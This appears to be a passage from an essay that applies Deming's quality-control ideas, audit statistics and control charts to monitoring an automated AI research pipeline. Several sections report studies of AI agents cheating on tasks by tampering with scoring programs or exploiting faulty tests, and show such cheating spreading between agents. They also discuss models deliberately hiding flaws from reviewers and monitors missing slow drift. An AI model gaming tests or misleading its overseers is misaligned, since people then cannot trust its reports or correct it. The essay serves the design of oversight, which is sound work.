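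If a research group uses a benchmark score as its specification instead, a result could meet that specification and still fail the people who rely on it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), automated researchers worked on ten known ways in which models misbehave, and public benchmarks or automated auditing tools measured the results. The paper acknowledges that these measures are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that the fixes may have harmed abilities nobody measured.

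### How many clean audits are enough?

Showing that a process meets a strict specification takes many audits. If auditors check n independent reports and the true rate of serious flaws is r, the chance that they find none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the flaw rate. For 300 clean audits, the limit is 0.99%. The usual shortcut, the "rule of three", approximates it as 3/n.

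Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported series of keyhole operations with no disastrous blood vessel injuries. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

The table gives the number of clean audits needed for different specifications, and the time this takes at 100 audits a week.

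| Tolerated rate of serious flaws | Clean audits needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | under a week |
| 1% | 299 | 3 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 weeks |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | almost 6 years |

A pipeline that meets the specification can still fail such a test. With a true flaw rate of 0.05%, half the tolerated 0.1%, it would get through 2,995 audits without a flaw only about 22% of the time. Even at 0.01%, it would fail about one time in four. If the auditors find one flaw, they need about 4,740 audits in total to show that the rate is below 0.1%. If they miss half of all serious flaws, the number of clean audits needed doubles.

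The calculation also assumes a constant flaw rate, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out. If the pipeline gets a new model in week 20 of the 30, most of the audits cover the old process.

The upper limit is a cautious figure rather than a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for a Bayesian calculation that starts from existing knowledge. They warn that using the cautious limit in later decisions can backfire, since someone who plans for a rate of 1% may reject a pipeline whose likely rate is far lower. A Bayesian calculation can also start from ignorance, but there are several standard ways to represent ignorance, and they give different estimates. After 300 clean audits, a uniform prior gives an expected flaw rate of 0.33%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 0.17%. Real prior knowledge would help more, but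 there may be little of it for a new AI system.

### When one flaw does most of the harm

All of these calculations count every serious flaw equally. Suppose two pipelines each produce 400 reports a week. Pipeline A has a flaw rate of 10%, and each flaw wastes one day of work, so it loses 40 days a week. Pipeline B has a flaw rate of 5%, and most of its flaws also waste one day, but one in 200 wastes 10,000 days. With 20 flaws a week, B has one of these large losses every ten weeks on average, so it loses about 1,020 days a week. A p-chart would show that B has half the flaw rate of A, but not that it wastes about 25 times as much work.

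Random audits would be slow to correct this impression. At 100 audits a week, auditors would find one of B's disastrous reports about every 40 weeks, and B would produce four in that time.

Auditing according to the stakes makes more sense. If ten of the 400 reports each week feed into a safety decision, a random sample of 100 will include only two or three of those ten on average. The auditors could read all ten, draw the other 90 at random from the rest, and keep separate charts for the two groups. One practitioner interviewed by Albertini and colleagues made a similar suggestion for fraud, which is so rare that a proportional sample contains few cases.

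Even if someone reads all the important reports, the reports may share errors. Suppose a decision to release a model rests on ten reports, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and the decision is mistaken only if all ten are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of a mistaken decision is one in ten billion. If all ten reports depend on the same assumption and can be wrong only if that assumption is false, the chance is one in ten. The average flaw rate is 10% in both cases.

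*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) treats this as a central danger of using AI to do safety research. Copies of the same model share its training and blind spots, so their reports can contain the same errors. A model may also invent a flawed measure of safety that later studies adopt. The paper is an argument and doesn't estimate how often this happens. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

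As a remedy, Bowkis and colleagues discuss basing the assessment on a few key reports, which makes shared assumptions easier to trace. If an AI system picks the reports, though, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Safety engineers also have methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Auditors would need such a method even if the flaw rate were zero. Bowkis and colleagues point out that reports can each be correct, with honest statements of uncertainty, and still lead to a wrong conclusion when someone combines them as if they were independent.

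## Why did Deming argue against relying on inspection?

Deming thought that a company that relies on inspection pays some workers to make defects and others to find them. He condensed his advice into 14 points in *Out of the Crisis*, his 1986 book for American managers. In point 3, as quoted in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, he told them to "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" and to "Eliminate the need for inspection on a mass basis", which they were to do "by building quality into the product in the first place".

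Mass inspection means checking every finished item to catch the bad ones. The head of the pipeline would be doing this if her auditors read all 400 reports each week and threw out the flawed ones.

### His reasons

An inspector can measure a shaft only after the lathe has cut it, so inspection to improve quality is "too late, ineffective, costly", as the Deming Institute quotes from the book. Deming credited the idea to Harold Dodge, a Bell Laboratories engineer he had trained under. Hunter's *Inspection is too late* quotes Dodge's version: "You can not inspect quality into a product."

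Inspection reduces the number of bad parts that reach customers. But by the time an inspector rejects a shaft, the factory has already paid for the steel and labour, and it must also pay for the inspector and the replacement. Deming (1989), in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of his book, added that nobody likes repairing rejected parts. They pile up until production runs short, and then people use them as they are.

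Inspection also blurs responsibility. Deming described a critical part that needed five inspectors' signatures. The first inspector checked it, and the others signed because they assumed he had. A printing firm had 11 people read every proof, and its books were still full of errors. If each reader had independently caught half the errors, only one in about 2,000 would have survived, so they were clearly relying on each other. The workers who make the product can also come to rely on inspectors. At a factory that inspected every finished item twice, Deming found that operators let small defects pass because they expected an inspector to deal with them.

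Deming objected mainly that catching a defect does nothing about its cause. A state office that issued car ownership papers kept misspelling names and mistyping serial numbers. The supervisor believed that only one error in seven came back for correction, and that those alone cost the state a million dollars a year. She wanted to buy $10,000 software that would flag inconsistent entries as the typists made them. Deming would have redesigned the forms and trained the typists first, and bought the software later.

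Her plan was better than he acknowledged. A check during typing catches an error while it is still easy to fix, and if the software had worked as well as she hoped, it would have paid for itself in four days. An AI system that runs a proof checker after each step of a proof gets a similar benefit from making the check part of the process.

### What he allowed

Deming wanted inspectors to measure small samples carefully and plot the results on control charts, as the pipeline's auditors do with their 100 reports. Hunter adds that the same data can show whether an attempted improvement worked.

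Deming also accepted full inspection where mistakes are unavoidable but intolerable, citing complex integrated circuits and bank paperwork. Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, points out that chip makers still had to sort their output three decades later. Makers of lead shot also sort theirs. They pour molten lead through a sieve, roll the solid drops down chutes and melt down the ones that aren't round enough. Baudin also criticises Deming for treating inspection by people and testing by machine as the same thing. A tired inspector may miss a defect, while well-calibrated test equipment gives consistent results, though the results are only as good as the tests people have programmed.

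AI research currently looks more like making chips than turning shafts, because nobody knows how to build a research pipeline that hardly ever produces a serious flaw. Deming's exception may therefore apply to it better than his general rule against relying on inspection.

### The red beads and the funnel

Deming used two demonstrations to show what happens when managers mistake common causes for special ones. In the first, he filled a box with 3,000 white beads and 750 red ones. Volunteers played factory workers whose job was to produce white beads. Each dipped a paddle with 50 hollows into the box, and every red bead that came up counted as a defect. Deming played the foreman, praising workers who drew few red beads and scolding those who drew many, although the workers had no control over how many they drew.

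A worker draws ten red beads on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so the control limits are about 1.5 and 18.5. In a typical round, chance alone separates the best and worst of six workers by about seven beads. *Out of the Crisis* has many real cases like this, and *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* describes the lesson as the danger of managing people by a system's randomness.

Managers could make the same mistake with the pipeline. Suppose five identical copies of an AI agent write the reports, each with a flaw rate of 10%, and auditors check 20 reports from each copy every week. On average, the highest weekly count for any copy will be 3.6 flawed reports and the lowest 0.6. A manager seeing these counts might well rewrite the prompt of the copy with the most flawed reports, although all five copies have the same flaw rate.

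The second demonstration shows how such corrections do harm. Someone drops a marble through a funnel aimed at a mark on a tabletop, notes where it stops, and repeats this 50 times. Deming compared four rules for moving the funnel between drops. In the table, σ² is the variance of the marble's error in one direction when the funnel stays still.

| Rule | Variance after n drops | What happens |
|---|---|---|
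| 1. Leave the funnel over the target | σ² | The marble stays as close as it can |
| 2. Move the funnel from its present position by the reverse of the last error | 2σ² | The spread grows by 41% |
| 3. Set the funnel as far from the target as the last error, on the opposite side | nσ² | The marble swings from side to side, further each time |
| 4. Set the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped | nσ² | The marble wanders away |

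The lathe operator who moves his tool after every shaft follows rule 2, and the Deming Institute calls such adjustments "tampering". Under rules 3 and 4, the marble's typical error after 50 drops is about seven times as large as under rule 1. Deming's example of rule 4 was a company where each new worker learns the job from the last one trained, so mistakes accumulate. A pipeline would follow rule 4 if it used each week's reports as models for the next week's.

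Leaving the funnel alone is best only if each error is independent of the one before. MacGregor (1990) replied in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* that errors are often not independent in continuous process industries, such as chemicals, and that engineers there had adjusted their processes for decades with excellent results. A batch of weak raw material may affect a reactor for hours, so a low reading now makes another low reading likely.

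If ρ is the correlation between successive errors, rule 2 multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the adjustments make no difference, and at 0.9 they cut the variance to a fifth. A rule that corrects only for the part of the last error likely to persist multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², which reduces it at any correlation other than zero.

The head of the pipeline should check whether bad weeks tend to follow bad weeks. If a difficult topic stays in the pipeline for a month, changing the prompts after the first bad week might help. But with only 100 audits, much of the weekly variation is sampling noise, which doesn't carry over to the next week. She should therefore adjust only a little.

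### The all-or-none rule

Deming also worked out when full inspection pays. Let p be the share of incoming parts that are defective and k₁ the cost of inspecting one part. If a defective part gets through, the factory has to take the finished product apart, repair it and test it again, at a cost of k₂. Either way, it needs a good part to replace each defective one, at an average cost of k. The average cost per part is

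k₁ + pk with inspection, and p(k₂ + k) without it.

The cost of replacements cancels, leaving a difference of k₁ − pk₂. Inspection is therefore cheaper if p is greater than k₁/k₂, and skipping it is cheaper if p is smaller. Inspecting half the parts is never cheapest except at the break-even point, because each additional inspection saves or loses the same amount on average.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists four assumptions behind the rule: there is only one kind of part, spares are available, the factory tests every finished product, and a product fails this test if and only if the part is defective. The calculation also assumes that inspectors make no mistakes and that the supplier's process is stable. The buyer therefore needs to keep checking small samples even when the rule favours no inspection.

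The first two rows of the table are Deming's examples, and the others apply the rule to the pipeline with invented costs.

| Item | Cost of checking one | Cost of missing a defect | Break-even rate | Actual rate | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit for a television | $0.30 | $30 | 1% | 0.015% | Check none |
| Bank transaction | $0.25 | $500 | 0.05% | 0.1% | Check all |
| Research report | $500 | $20,000 | 2.5% | 10% | Check all |
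| Report behind a major safety decision | $500 | $20 million | 0.0025% | 10% | Check all |

The television maker was checking every circuit. This wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 circuits. That was nearly a tenth of the cost of making the set.

The pipeline should instead audit all 400 reports, which would cost $200,000 a week. Auditing none would let through 40 flaws costing $800,000. The present sample of 100 costs $50,000 and leaves about 30 flaws in the other reports, for a total of $650,000. These figures exclude the cost of rewriting flawed reports.

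They also assume that auditors catch every serious flaw. Deming warned that someone checking bank transactions may find only half the errors, or two-thirds at best. If auditors catch half the serious flaws, each audit prevents half as much harm and the break-even rate doubles to 5%. The pipeline should still audit everything. For banks, Deming preferred to have two people do the same calculation separately and have a machine compare the answers. This works much less well with two copies of the same AI model, because both may make the same mistake.

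When a missed flaw costs $20 million, even a very good pipeline needs full auditing. At a flaw rate of 0.01%, it would produce one serious flaw every 25 weeks on average, and the expected harm would be $800,000 a week. Stopping the audits would be justified only if the flaw rate were below 1 in 40,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 120,000 clean audits, or almost six years of auditing every report.

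This result is consistent with Deming's opposition to mass inspection. His rule takes the defect rate as given, and he wanted managers to lower it. About 2% of one car maker's engines were failing, which was close to the break-even rate for testing. Deming advised the company to keep testing every engine while improving them until it could safely stop.

Getting the defect rate low enough is hard when a product has many parts. In Deming's example, a car boot has 70 welded joints, each with a 1 in 2,100 chance of failing, so about one boot in 30 leaks. Similarly, if a report depends on 20 steps and each has a 0.5% chance of a serious error, nearly 10% of reports will be flawed. For fewer than 1 in 40,000 reports to be flawed, each step would have to go wrong less than once in 800,000 times.

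The rule's assumption that a final test will catch defects is the one that fits research worst. A television with a bad circuit fails before it leaves the factory, but a flawed report may never visibly fail. Deming called defects that only the customer can discover "latent", and thought the best remedy was a better process. He also admitted that nobody can estimate what a company loses when a defect drives customers away, which was one reason he warned against managing by visible figures alone. For a report that influences a safety decision, k₂ is at least as uncertain. The rule is still useful because the head of the pipeline can calculate how low k₂ would have to be for her to stop auditing. At a flaw rate of 10% and $500 per audit, it would have to be below $5,000.

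### Acceptance sampling

Many factories chose a compromise called acceptance sampling. Inspectors test a sample from each delivery and accept the whole delivery if the sample contains few enough defects. Under the best-known plans, they inspect every remaining item if the sample contains too many. Dodge, who had said that nobody could inspect quality into a product, published the tables for these plans with his colleague Harry Romig. The buyer chooses a limit, from 0.1% to 10%, on the average share of items that are still defective after inspection. According to Western Electric's handbook, the right plan then keeps the total number of inspected pieces as low as possible.

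Deming thought this was the wrong quantity to minimise, because it leaves out the cost of the defects that get through. He remarked that a buyer who accepts 3% defects is telling the supplier he wants three bad items in every hundred.

Deming also showed that if a process is stable, a sample from a delivery contains no information about the rest of it. Suppose a pipeline delivers 400 reports, each with an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw, and auditors check 100 of them. Whether they find 15 flawed reports or five, the expected number among the other 300 is 30. Tossing a coin would therefore be just as good a way to decide whether to audit the rest, and would take less work than checking a sample.

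A sample with fewer defects can even mean that the rest of the delivery has more. Suppose one of 20 machines makes only defective parts, the others make none, and every delivery contains the same number of parts from each machine. Every delivery then has exactly 5% defects, so each defect in the sample leaves one fewer in the remainder. A buyer who accepted only deliveries with clean samples would be choosing those with more defects in the remainder.

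But Deming doubted that any real process is perfectly steady, and a sample becomes informative when quality varies. Suppose the pipeline's flaw rate is 5% in half of all weeks and 15% in the other half. Finding 15 flaws in a sample of 100 reports makes a bad week about 1,100 times as likely as a good one, so the head of the pipeline should expect about 45 flaws in the other 300 reports. But the sample wouldn't change her decision, because both flaw rates exceed the break-even rate of 2.5% and she should audit every report either way.

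For supplies of unpredictable quality, Deming recommended rules by Joyce Orsini. If a missed defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, the buyer inspects everything. If it costs less than ten times as much, the buyer inspects nothing. In between, the buyer tests 200 items and inspects the rest only if at least one is defective. For ordinary reports, a missed flaw costs 40 times as much as an inspection, so the auditors would start with 200 reports. At a flaw rate of 10%, they would almost certainly find a flaw and have to read the rest.

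### Judging research by the process behind it

Deming's alternative to mass inspection depends on evidence about the process. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related distinction for AI systems that do alignment research, which aims to make AI behave as people intend. Output-focused evaluation examines the research itself, while process-focused evaluation examines whatever produced it. For example, someone checking the accuracy of a string theory textbook can try to follow the physics, or can look into the authors' reputation and the peer review.

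Most people combine the two. A manager reviewing an employee's code may catch honest mistakes but not a bug the employee has deliberately hidden. In that case, the review is convincing only if the manager also has reason to think the employee is honest. Carlsmith notes that people often have such evidence about colleagues but may find it harder to get about AI systems.

He thinks process evidence becomes more important as research becomes harder to check, and suggests ways to gather it. If people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. This gives them some evidence of how it will do on level 3, unless the model is deliberately misleading them. They can also use tools to look inside the model for signs of deception.

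Deming wanted to improve the process, whereas Carlsmith mainly wants to know when to trust its output. A larger difference is that factories were already good at inspection when they decided to do less of it. Baudin says the major car companies made this change in the 1980s and kept many inspections, but used them mainly to control the process and learn from it. A buyer who trusted a supplier's control charts could still measure any shaft in a delivery.

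Deming complained that inspectors were unreliable, but factories could measure how unreliable they were. He suggested putting 200 items through both the everyday test and a more trustworthy master test, then counting the disagreements. Many research questions have no master test. Two auditors can compare their verdicts, but as Deming observed of two men who graded hides, agreement shows only that they classify things the same way, and both could be wrong.

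Factories also learned more from each item than auditors learn from each report, because a measurement shows how close a part came to failing, while an audit verdict doesn't show how close a report came to having a serious flaw. The better lathe's specification limits are five standard deviations from its mean. If its diameters follow a normal distribution, fewer than one shaft in a million is outside those limits, and an engineer can estimate this from the mean and spread of a hundred or so shafts. With pass/fail verdicts, she would need about three million inspections without a failure to show the same thing.

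Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating research that experiments or mathematics can check than about conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking through the arguments. Suppose experiments can settle the questions in 300 of the pipeline's 400 weekly reports, and the 10% flaw rate comes from audits of those 300. The same model writes the other 100, and they go through the same review steps, which is some reason to expect a similar rate. But the model may learn to avoid the mistakes that experiments expose and keep making others, and the head of the pipeline would have no reliable audits of the other 100 reports with which to check.

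## Can an AI research process be stable enough to chart?

An AI research pipeline can be stable enough to chart for a while, but probably only if the people who run it don't change it. The limits on a p-chart are calculated from past output, so they are useful only while the process stays the same. Setting them takes about 25 weeks of audits, and in that time the pipeline may get a new model, two new search tools and a different set of questions.

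### What moves the process

A new model can be the largest of these disturbances, and its effect is hard to predict. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* of December 2026 with others from the same test, reported in 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) and in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

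| Model | Company | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A faked test result would often be a serious flaw, although cheating and serious flaws are not the same thing. The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Even the seemingly routine upgrade from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 cuts the rate by about 70%. The rates are imprecise, but Faisal's confidence interval for Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, is still well below Opus 5's 14.1%.

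An improvement of that size would make the control limits on the pipeline's chart out of date. Suppose a new model cut the rate of serious flaws from 10% to 3% and nobody recalculated the limits. The upper limit would still be 19 flawed reports in 100, so the rate could later triple to 9% with almost no chance of a signal.

A new model may also change very little. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the cheating rates that the UK AI Security Institute measured for three successive OpenAI models: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each figure comes from 475 runs and has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so all three models could have the same underlying rate. CyberScoop reports that the institute found no relation between cheating and capability. If serious flaws are also unrelated to capability, the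 head of the pipeline has to measure the new baseline, because she can't work it out from a model's benchmark scores.

Small edits to a prompt can matter too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and told them not to cheat. Of 68 agents that had no earlier work to look at, 4 cheated. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 did. An engineer might add a sentence like that for good reasons without thinking of it as a change to the process.

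Topics shift even if nobody changes the pipeline. Suppose a pipeline has a flaw rate of 5% on easy questions and 25% on hard ones. With 300 easy questions and 100 hard ones a week, the overall rate is 10%. If clients start sending 200 of each, it rises to 15%, although the rate for each kind of question hasn't changed.

Agents that read earlier results can also change the process themselves. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the second round to 30% three rounds later, even though nobody had changed the model or the instructions.

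The effect had limits. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents counted followed the rule. Models also differ in how readily they copy. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid studied only programming problems with a faulty test, so the numbers don't transfer to research reports. But the results show that freezing a model doesn't guarantee a stable process when its agents share their work.

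### The dispute over software

Software engineers have already argued about whether control charts suit work that never repeats exactly. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University created CMMI, which rates how well companies develop software. Under the 2006 version, a company could not rise above level 3 of 5 without using statistical process control, a requirement some engineers found odd.

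In *Is Statistical Process Control Applicable to Software Development Processes?*, Bob Raczynski begins by noting that factories use control charts on the production line, which makes copies of a finished design, and not on the engineers' design work. A software company also makes copies, but they are perfect, so only the engineering is left to chart.

He expects the control limits for engineering work to be too wide. If a machine makes screws from iron one day and brass the next, each metal has its own pattern of variation, and a chart that mixes them has wider limits than a chart of either. Software teams mix many more than two kinds of work. If they kept a separate chart for each kind, most charts would have too few points to be useful.

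Raczynski also doubts that anyone can count software defects fairly. If one supplier's 100,000 feet of cable has 20 defects and another's 10,000 feet has 10, the first supplier's cable has one fifth as many defects per foot. Code has no equivalent of feet, because two programs of the same length can offer very different numbers of chances to make a mistake. The pipeline's pass/fail verdict has the same problem, because a 199-page proof has more places to go wrong than a short note, but each counts as one report.

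Raczynski's remaining objection is that special causes in software are often human. A factory can replace a worn roller, but a code reviewer may be having a bad week because of a divorce, lack of sleep or an attempt to quit smoking. This is much less of a problem for an AI pipeline, because an engineer can freeze the model, log every prompt and rerun the same question with and without a suspected fault. Raczynski sorts processes in a table by how closely their inputs and processing steps repeat. A frozen pipeline would have nearly identical processing steps but varying inputs, which puts it in a cell he left empty, between the factory and the software team.

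The magazine IEEE Software printed both sides of this question in *Point/Counterpoint* (Weller, Card and colleagues, 2008). Raczynski and Bill Curtis argued that software tasks mix skill levels, components and project conditions so thoroughly that control charts lose much of their power. In reply, Ed Weller and David Card recommended charts for key subprocesses, under the right conditions, as one tool among several.

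Data from a real software project can support either side. In *CMM Level 4 Quantitative Analysis and Defect Prevention With Project Examples*, Florence charted the defects engineers found when reviewing each other's requirements and code. Three points were above the upper limit.

| What reviewers counted | Point | Upper limit | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects per 100 requirements | 28.9 | 14.5 | The document described a user interface, the others applications | Take it off the chart |
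| Defects per 1,000 lines of code, 1997 | 65.0 | 56.5 | The project had just introduced coding standards | Train people before such changes |
| Defects per 1,000 lines of code, 1998 | 60.0 | 42.8 | The sample was database code, the others application code | Take it off the chart |

Florence concludes that charts work easily and effectively for software. The coding standards are a good example, because the chart revealed a real disturbance that managers could prevent next time. But the other two signals mainly showed that the chart mixed different kinds of work, which is Raczynski's complaint. The user interface document raised the average so much that another document, with 3.1 defects per 100 requirements, fell below its lower limit of 5.0. When Florence removed the interface document, the other one was back within the limits.

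These charts had only six to eight points each, and the company was trying to reach levels 4 and 5, which required SPC whether or not it helped. A later review, *Statistical Process Control for Software* (Baldassarre, Boffoli and Caivano), found only a few published successes. It attributes this partly to measurement, because software reviewers may miss many defects, while factory inspectors find nearly all of them. It also points out that stopping and restarting a software process costs little, so a team can recalculate its limits more often than a factory can. Stopping and restarting an AI pipeline also costs little, so a team running one can recalculate its limits often too.

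*Monitoring the software development process using a short-run control chart* (Chang and Tong, 2012) lists the problems that earlier papers raised. Mixed causes and a shortage of data appear under Raczynski and Curtis, as one would expect, but also under Weller and Card. The two sides seem to have agreed on the problems with software data but not on whether a careful team could work around them.

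An AI pipeline has one clear advantage over those teams: volume. Splitting the software data left only a handful of points on each chart. The pipeline produces 400 reports a week, enough to fill several charts if someone pays for the audits.

### When reports share their errors

All the calculations so far for a normal week have assumed that one report's flaws are independent of another's. But reports from the same week may use the same faulty dataset, cite the same mistaken result or cover the same difficult topic. Bowkis and colleagues' warning about shared blind spots applies here too. In Vaid's networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

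Let ρ be the correlation between the verdicts on two reports from the same week. If auditors check m reports, the variance of the share with serious flaws is

p(1 − p)/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect. It equals 1 if the reports are independent. It grows with m because each report is correlated with each of the m − 1 others.

Even a small correlation between reports from the same week can greatly reduce the information in a sample. Suppose ρ is 0.05 and 10% of reports have a serious flaw. If one report has a serious flaw, the chance that another from the same week has one rises only to 14.5%. But with 100 audits, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the sample contains about as much information as 17 independent reports.

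The standard error rises from 3 percentage points to 7.3. The upper limit rises from 19% to 32%, and there is no lower limit, because three standard errors below 10% is less than zero. The rise to 15% was 1.67 standard errors and is now 0.68.

If the head of the pipeline doesn't know about the correlation and keeps the old limits, she will get a false alarm in about one week in nine, which is about as often as a chart of independent reports signals after a real rise to 15%. This false alarm rate assumes that the underlying weekly rate follows a beta distribution, a common choice for proportions, and that weeks are independent. With the wider limits, false alarms come about every 80 weeks instead of every 500, and the chart takes about 20 weeks to signal the rise instead of nine.

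Auditing more reports from the same week adds little evidence about the pipeline's long-run rate of flawed reports. If auditors read all 400, they know exactly how many were flawed that week, but the 400 count as only 19 independent reports when estimating the long-run rate. Reading more reports can't raise that number above 1/ρ, which is 20. To learn more, they would need more weeks of reports or less correlation between reports.

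The correlation of 0.05 is only an assumption, and the true value could be much higher where agents build on each other's work. She can estimate it from her own baseline. If reports are independent, the weekly count of flawed reports should have a variance of about 9. With a correlation of 0.05, the variance would be about 54, and she could easily detect the difference with 25 weeks of data. She could then set the limits from the variation she observes between weeks. That protects her from false alarms, but any baseline weeks when something really had gone wrong will widen the limits too.

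It would be better to find out what the flawed reports have in common. If every flawed report in a bad week used the same dataset, whoever runs the process can replace that dataset.

### What should count as stable?

Deming thought no real process is steady. If "in control" means that a process's output distribution never changes, he was surely right, and a research pipeline's distribution changes sooner than a lathe's.

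Woodall replies that a process can be in control in a broader sense if a statistical model of it stays the same while the output changes. The pipeline with changing topics fits this definition. Its overall flaw rate rises from 10% to 15%, but the rates of 5% for easy questions and 25% for hard ones stay the same, so anyone who knows the week's mix of questions can predict the number of flaws. The pipeline with correlated errors can also fit. With a correlation of 0.05, its underlying flaw rate varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points, but the model is stable if that spread stays constant.

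Woodall's definition makes far more processes eligible for a chart, but it also gives the analyst more ways to explain away bad results. After a week with 20 flawed reports, she could decide that the questions were unusually hard, add a term for them to the model, and declare the pipeline in control. She should choose the model before she sees the results, and test it on data from weeks she didn't use to build it.

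### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to adjust for difficulty, as hospitals do when they compare surgeons whose patients differ in risk. The head of the pipeline can plot the number of flawed reports minus the number she expected from that week's questions. If half the questions were easy and half were hard, she would expect 15 flawed reports in 100, so finding 15 would put the point at zero.

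A CUSUM chart can make the same adjustment for each report. Let pᵢ be the normal flaw rate for a report of its difficulty, and let R be the factor by which a change multiplies the odds of a flaw. A rise from 10% to 15% corresponds to an R of 1.59. The scores are then

ln R − ln(1 − pᵢ + R pᵢ) for a flawed report, and −ln(1 − pᵢ + R pᵢ) for a sound one.

A flawed report adds 0.43 to the total if the question was easy and 0.33 if it was hard. A sound report subtracts 0.03 if the question was easy and 0.14 if it was hard.

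The adjustment depends on accurate difficulty ratings. Suppose auditors check 75 easy reports and 25 hard ones, but the rater labels 25 of the easy ones hard. The chart will allow for 15 flawed reports instead of ten, so a real rise in the flaw rate to 15% will look normal. Someone should rate each question before the pipeline answers it, using fixed rules. An AI judge could do this, but the judge may also change over time.

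Separate charts for each task type avoid the need for ratings on a common scale. The pipeline's 100 weekly audits might cover four topics, with 25 reports each and a normal flaw rate of 10%. The upper limit for each chart is then 28%, so a chart signals when at least eight of its 25 reports are flawed. If the rate rises to 15% in one topic only, that topic's chart takes about 39 weeks to signal. A single chart of all the reports would take roughly 130 weeks, because the other three topics dilute the change. But four charts together give a false alarm about every 110 weeks, compared with every 500 for the single chart. Splitting the audits among 20 topics would leave each chart with five reports a week, too few to detect much except a very large rise in the flaw rate.

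Self-starting charts do without a separate baseline period. Chang and Tong recommend a version called the Q chart, which the statistician Charles Quesenberry developed for factories with short production runs. For normally distributed measurements, the r-th point is

Qᵣ = Φ⁻¹{ Gᵣ₋₂[ √((r − 1)/r) × (Xᵣ − X̄ᵣ₋₁)/Sᵣ₋₁ ] }.

Here X̄ᵣ₋₁ and Sᵣ₋₁ are the mean and standard deviation of all earlier measurements. The part in square brackets measures how far the new measurement is from that mean, allowing for the uncertainty in both estimates. G is Student's t distribution with r − 2 degrees of freedom, and Φ⁻¹ converts the result to the scale of a standard normal variable. The limits are always −3 and 3, and plotting can begin with the third measurement. Quesenberry also worked out versions for pass/fail data.

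A self-starting chart adds every new point to its baseline, so a lasting change becomes harder to detect over time. Suppose the pipeline runs normally for four weeks and then its flaw rate rises to 15%. After five bad weeks, the overall average is 12.8%, so the next bad week is only 2.2 points above it on average. If the chart didn't signal in the first few bad weeks, it probably won't. After 25 normal weeks and five bad ones, the gap would still be 4.2 points. The chart gives her something to look at immediately, but it needs a long stable period before it can reliably detect a modest change.

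A process that keeps learning never has a stable period. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested control charts on simulated groups of AI agents. Each group had five agents using the same language model, each with a memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers and ten had answers that changed from time to time, such as "What is the weather today?" Each agent started with a fifth of the answers and learned the rest by questioning the others.

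To monitor a group, Helm and colleagues asked every agent the questions at each step and converted the replies into numerical vectors. They used the distances between these vectors to calculate a single number for the state of the whole group, which they plotted on a Shewhart chart.

With a fixed baseline taken from steps 100 to 300, the line drifted below the lower limit as the agents kept learning, causing repeated false alarms. The line stayed mostly inside the limits when a moving baseline of the latest 200 steps was used instead.

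A moving baseline can adjust to slow deterioration as easily as it adjusts to learning. Helm and colleagues tested this by making one agent give useless replies up to 75% of the time. The chart signalled clearly when the change took ten steps. When it took 800, the control limits moved with the plotted line, which stayed mostly inside them, while the other agents' accuracy settled at a lower level. The paper also proves that, under simple assumptions, a chart with a moving baseline can detect a sudden, lasting shift only until the baseline window contains nothing but data from after the shift. After that, it signals no more often than if nothing had changed. The same happens to a CUSUM chart if its baseline moves. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitoring method can ignore all legitimate learning and still catch every harmful drift.

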